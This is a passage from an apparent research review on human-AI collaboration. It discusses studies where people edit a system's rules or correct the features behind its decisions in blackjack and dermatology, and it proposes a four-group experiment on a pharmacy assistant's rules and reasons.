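People understood the AI much better when they had written its rules. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." But the AI became less accurate on the data the researchers had originally trained it for. This was partly due to the experiment's design, because participants received guidelines drawn from a different part of the data, and their edits made the AI better suited to those guidelines. On the guideline data, the groups' averages differed widely, but the study's overall test found no significant difference.

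Editing is therefore worthwhile only when the editor knows better than the system. In a preliminary study with 14 people, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning to more accurate guideline rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that editing can reinforce mistakes when people don't know the subject well. The AI's help offset part of the loss and cut the average number of edits from 14 to 9.

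Users can also predict a decision without knowing whether it is right. A pharmacist who writes the wrong maximum dose into a rule can predict exactly what the assistant will tell customers and still not realise that the dose is wrong. The software in this study always applied the edited rules, but a language model may not. A pharmacist who writes rule C and assumes that every under-18 will get a referral could therefore trust the assistant too much.

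### Correcting the facts behind a decision

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct the facts a system used rather than its rules. Their models first identify features of a picture, then use them to make a decision. When a user corrects a wrong feature, the decision updates. This is like letting a customer change "under 18: no" to "yes" in a structured verdict from the pharmacy's assistant.

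In one experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some saw only the suggested move, while others also saw features that explained it, such as the total of the player's cards, which anyone can check by looking at the table. With a reliable model, people who saw the features played with an average accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 84.6% for those who didn't. With a less reliable model, the averages were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement was just significant in a one-sided test. These explanations were easy to verify, which fits Fok and Weld's account of when explanations help.

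Letting people correct features added little. In games where people made corrections, they agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% in games where they made none, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign of misplaced trust. People may feel that a suggestion is partly their own after they adjust the facts behind it. However, only 23 of the 52 people who could make corrections did so, and those 23 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

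A second experiment, with 12 doctors and trainees who had experience in dermatology, suggests the opposite about trust. They diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of a model that was right 70% of the time. They agreed with the model's first suggestion in 65.6% of the cases where they corrected its features, and in 81.8% of the cases where they didn't. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy. It could also mean that participants made corrections when they already disagreed. The participants' own accuracy was nearly the same either way, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

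### Testing rules and reasons together

None of these experiments varied a model's rules and its stated reasons independently. The editable decision trees come closest, but their rules were also the explanation, so changing one changed the other. The pharmacy wants to know whether a reason that cites written rules helps people more than an ordinary reason does.

An experiment on this would need four groups: answers from an assistant with the pharmacy's rules and from one without them, each with and without reasons. Every group would see both right and wrong answers. The researchers would measure the gap between the two acceptance rates in each group and calculate

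$$(g_{\text{rules, reasons}} - g_{\text{rules, no reasons}}) - (g_{\text{no rules, reasons}} - g_{\text{no rules, no reasons}}),$$

where $g$ is the gap. If reasons widened the gap by 15 points when the assistant had rules and by 5 points when it didn't, the result would be 10 points, and the rules would have made the reasons more useful. If the result were zero, the rules might still have produced better answers, but they would not have helped customers recognise the bad ones. The researchers would also need to give some people the rules and the leaflet, so that they could check the citations.
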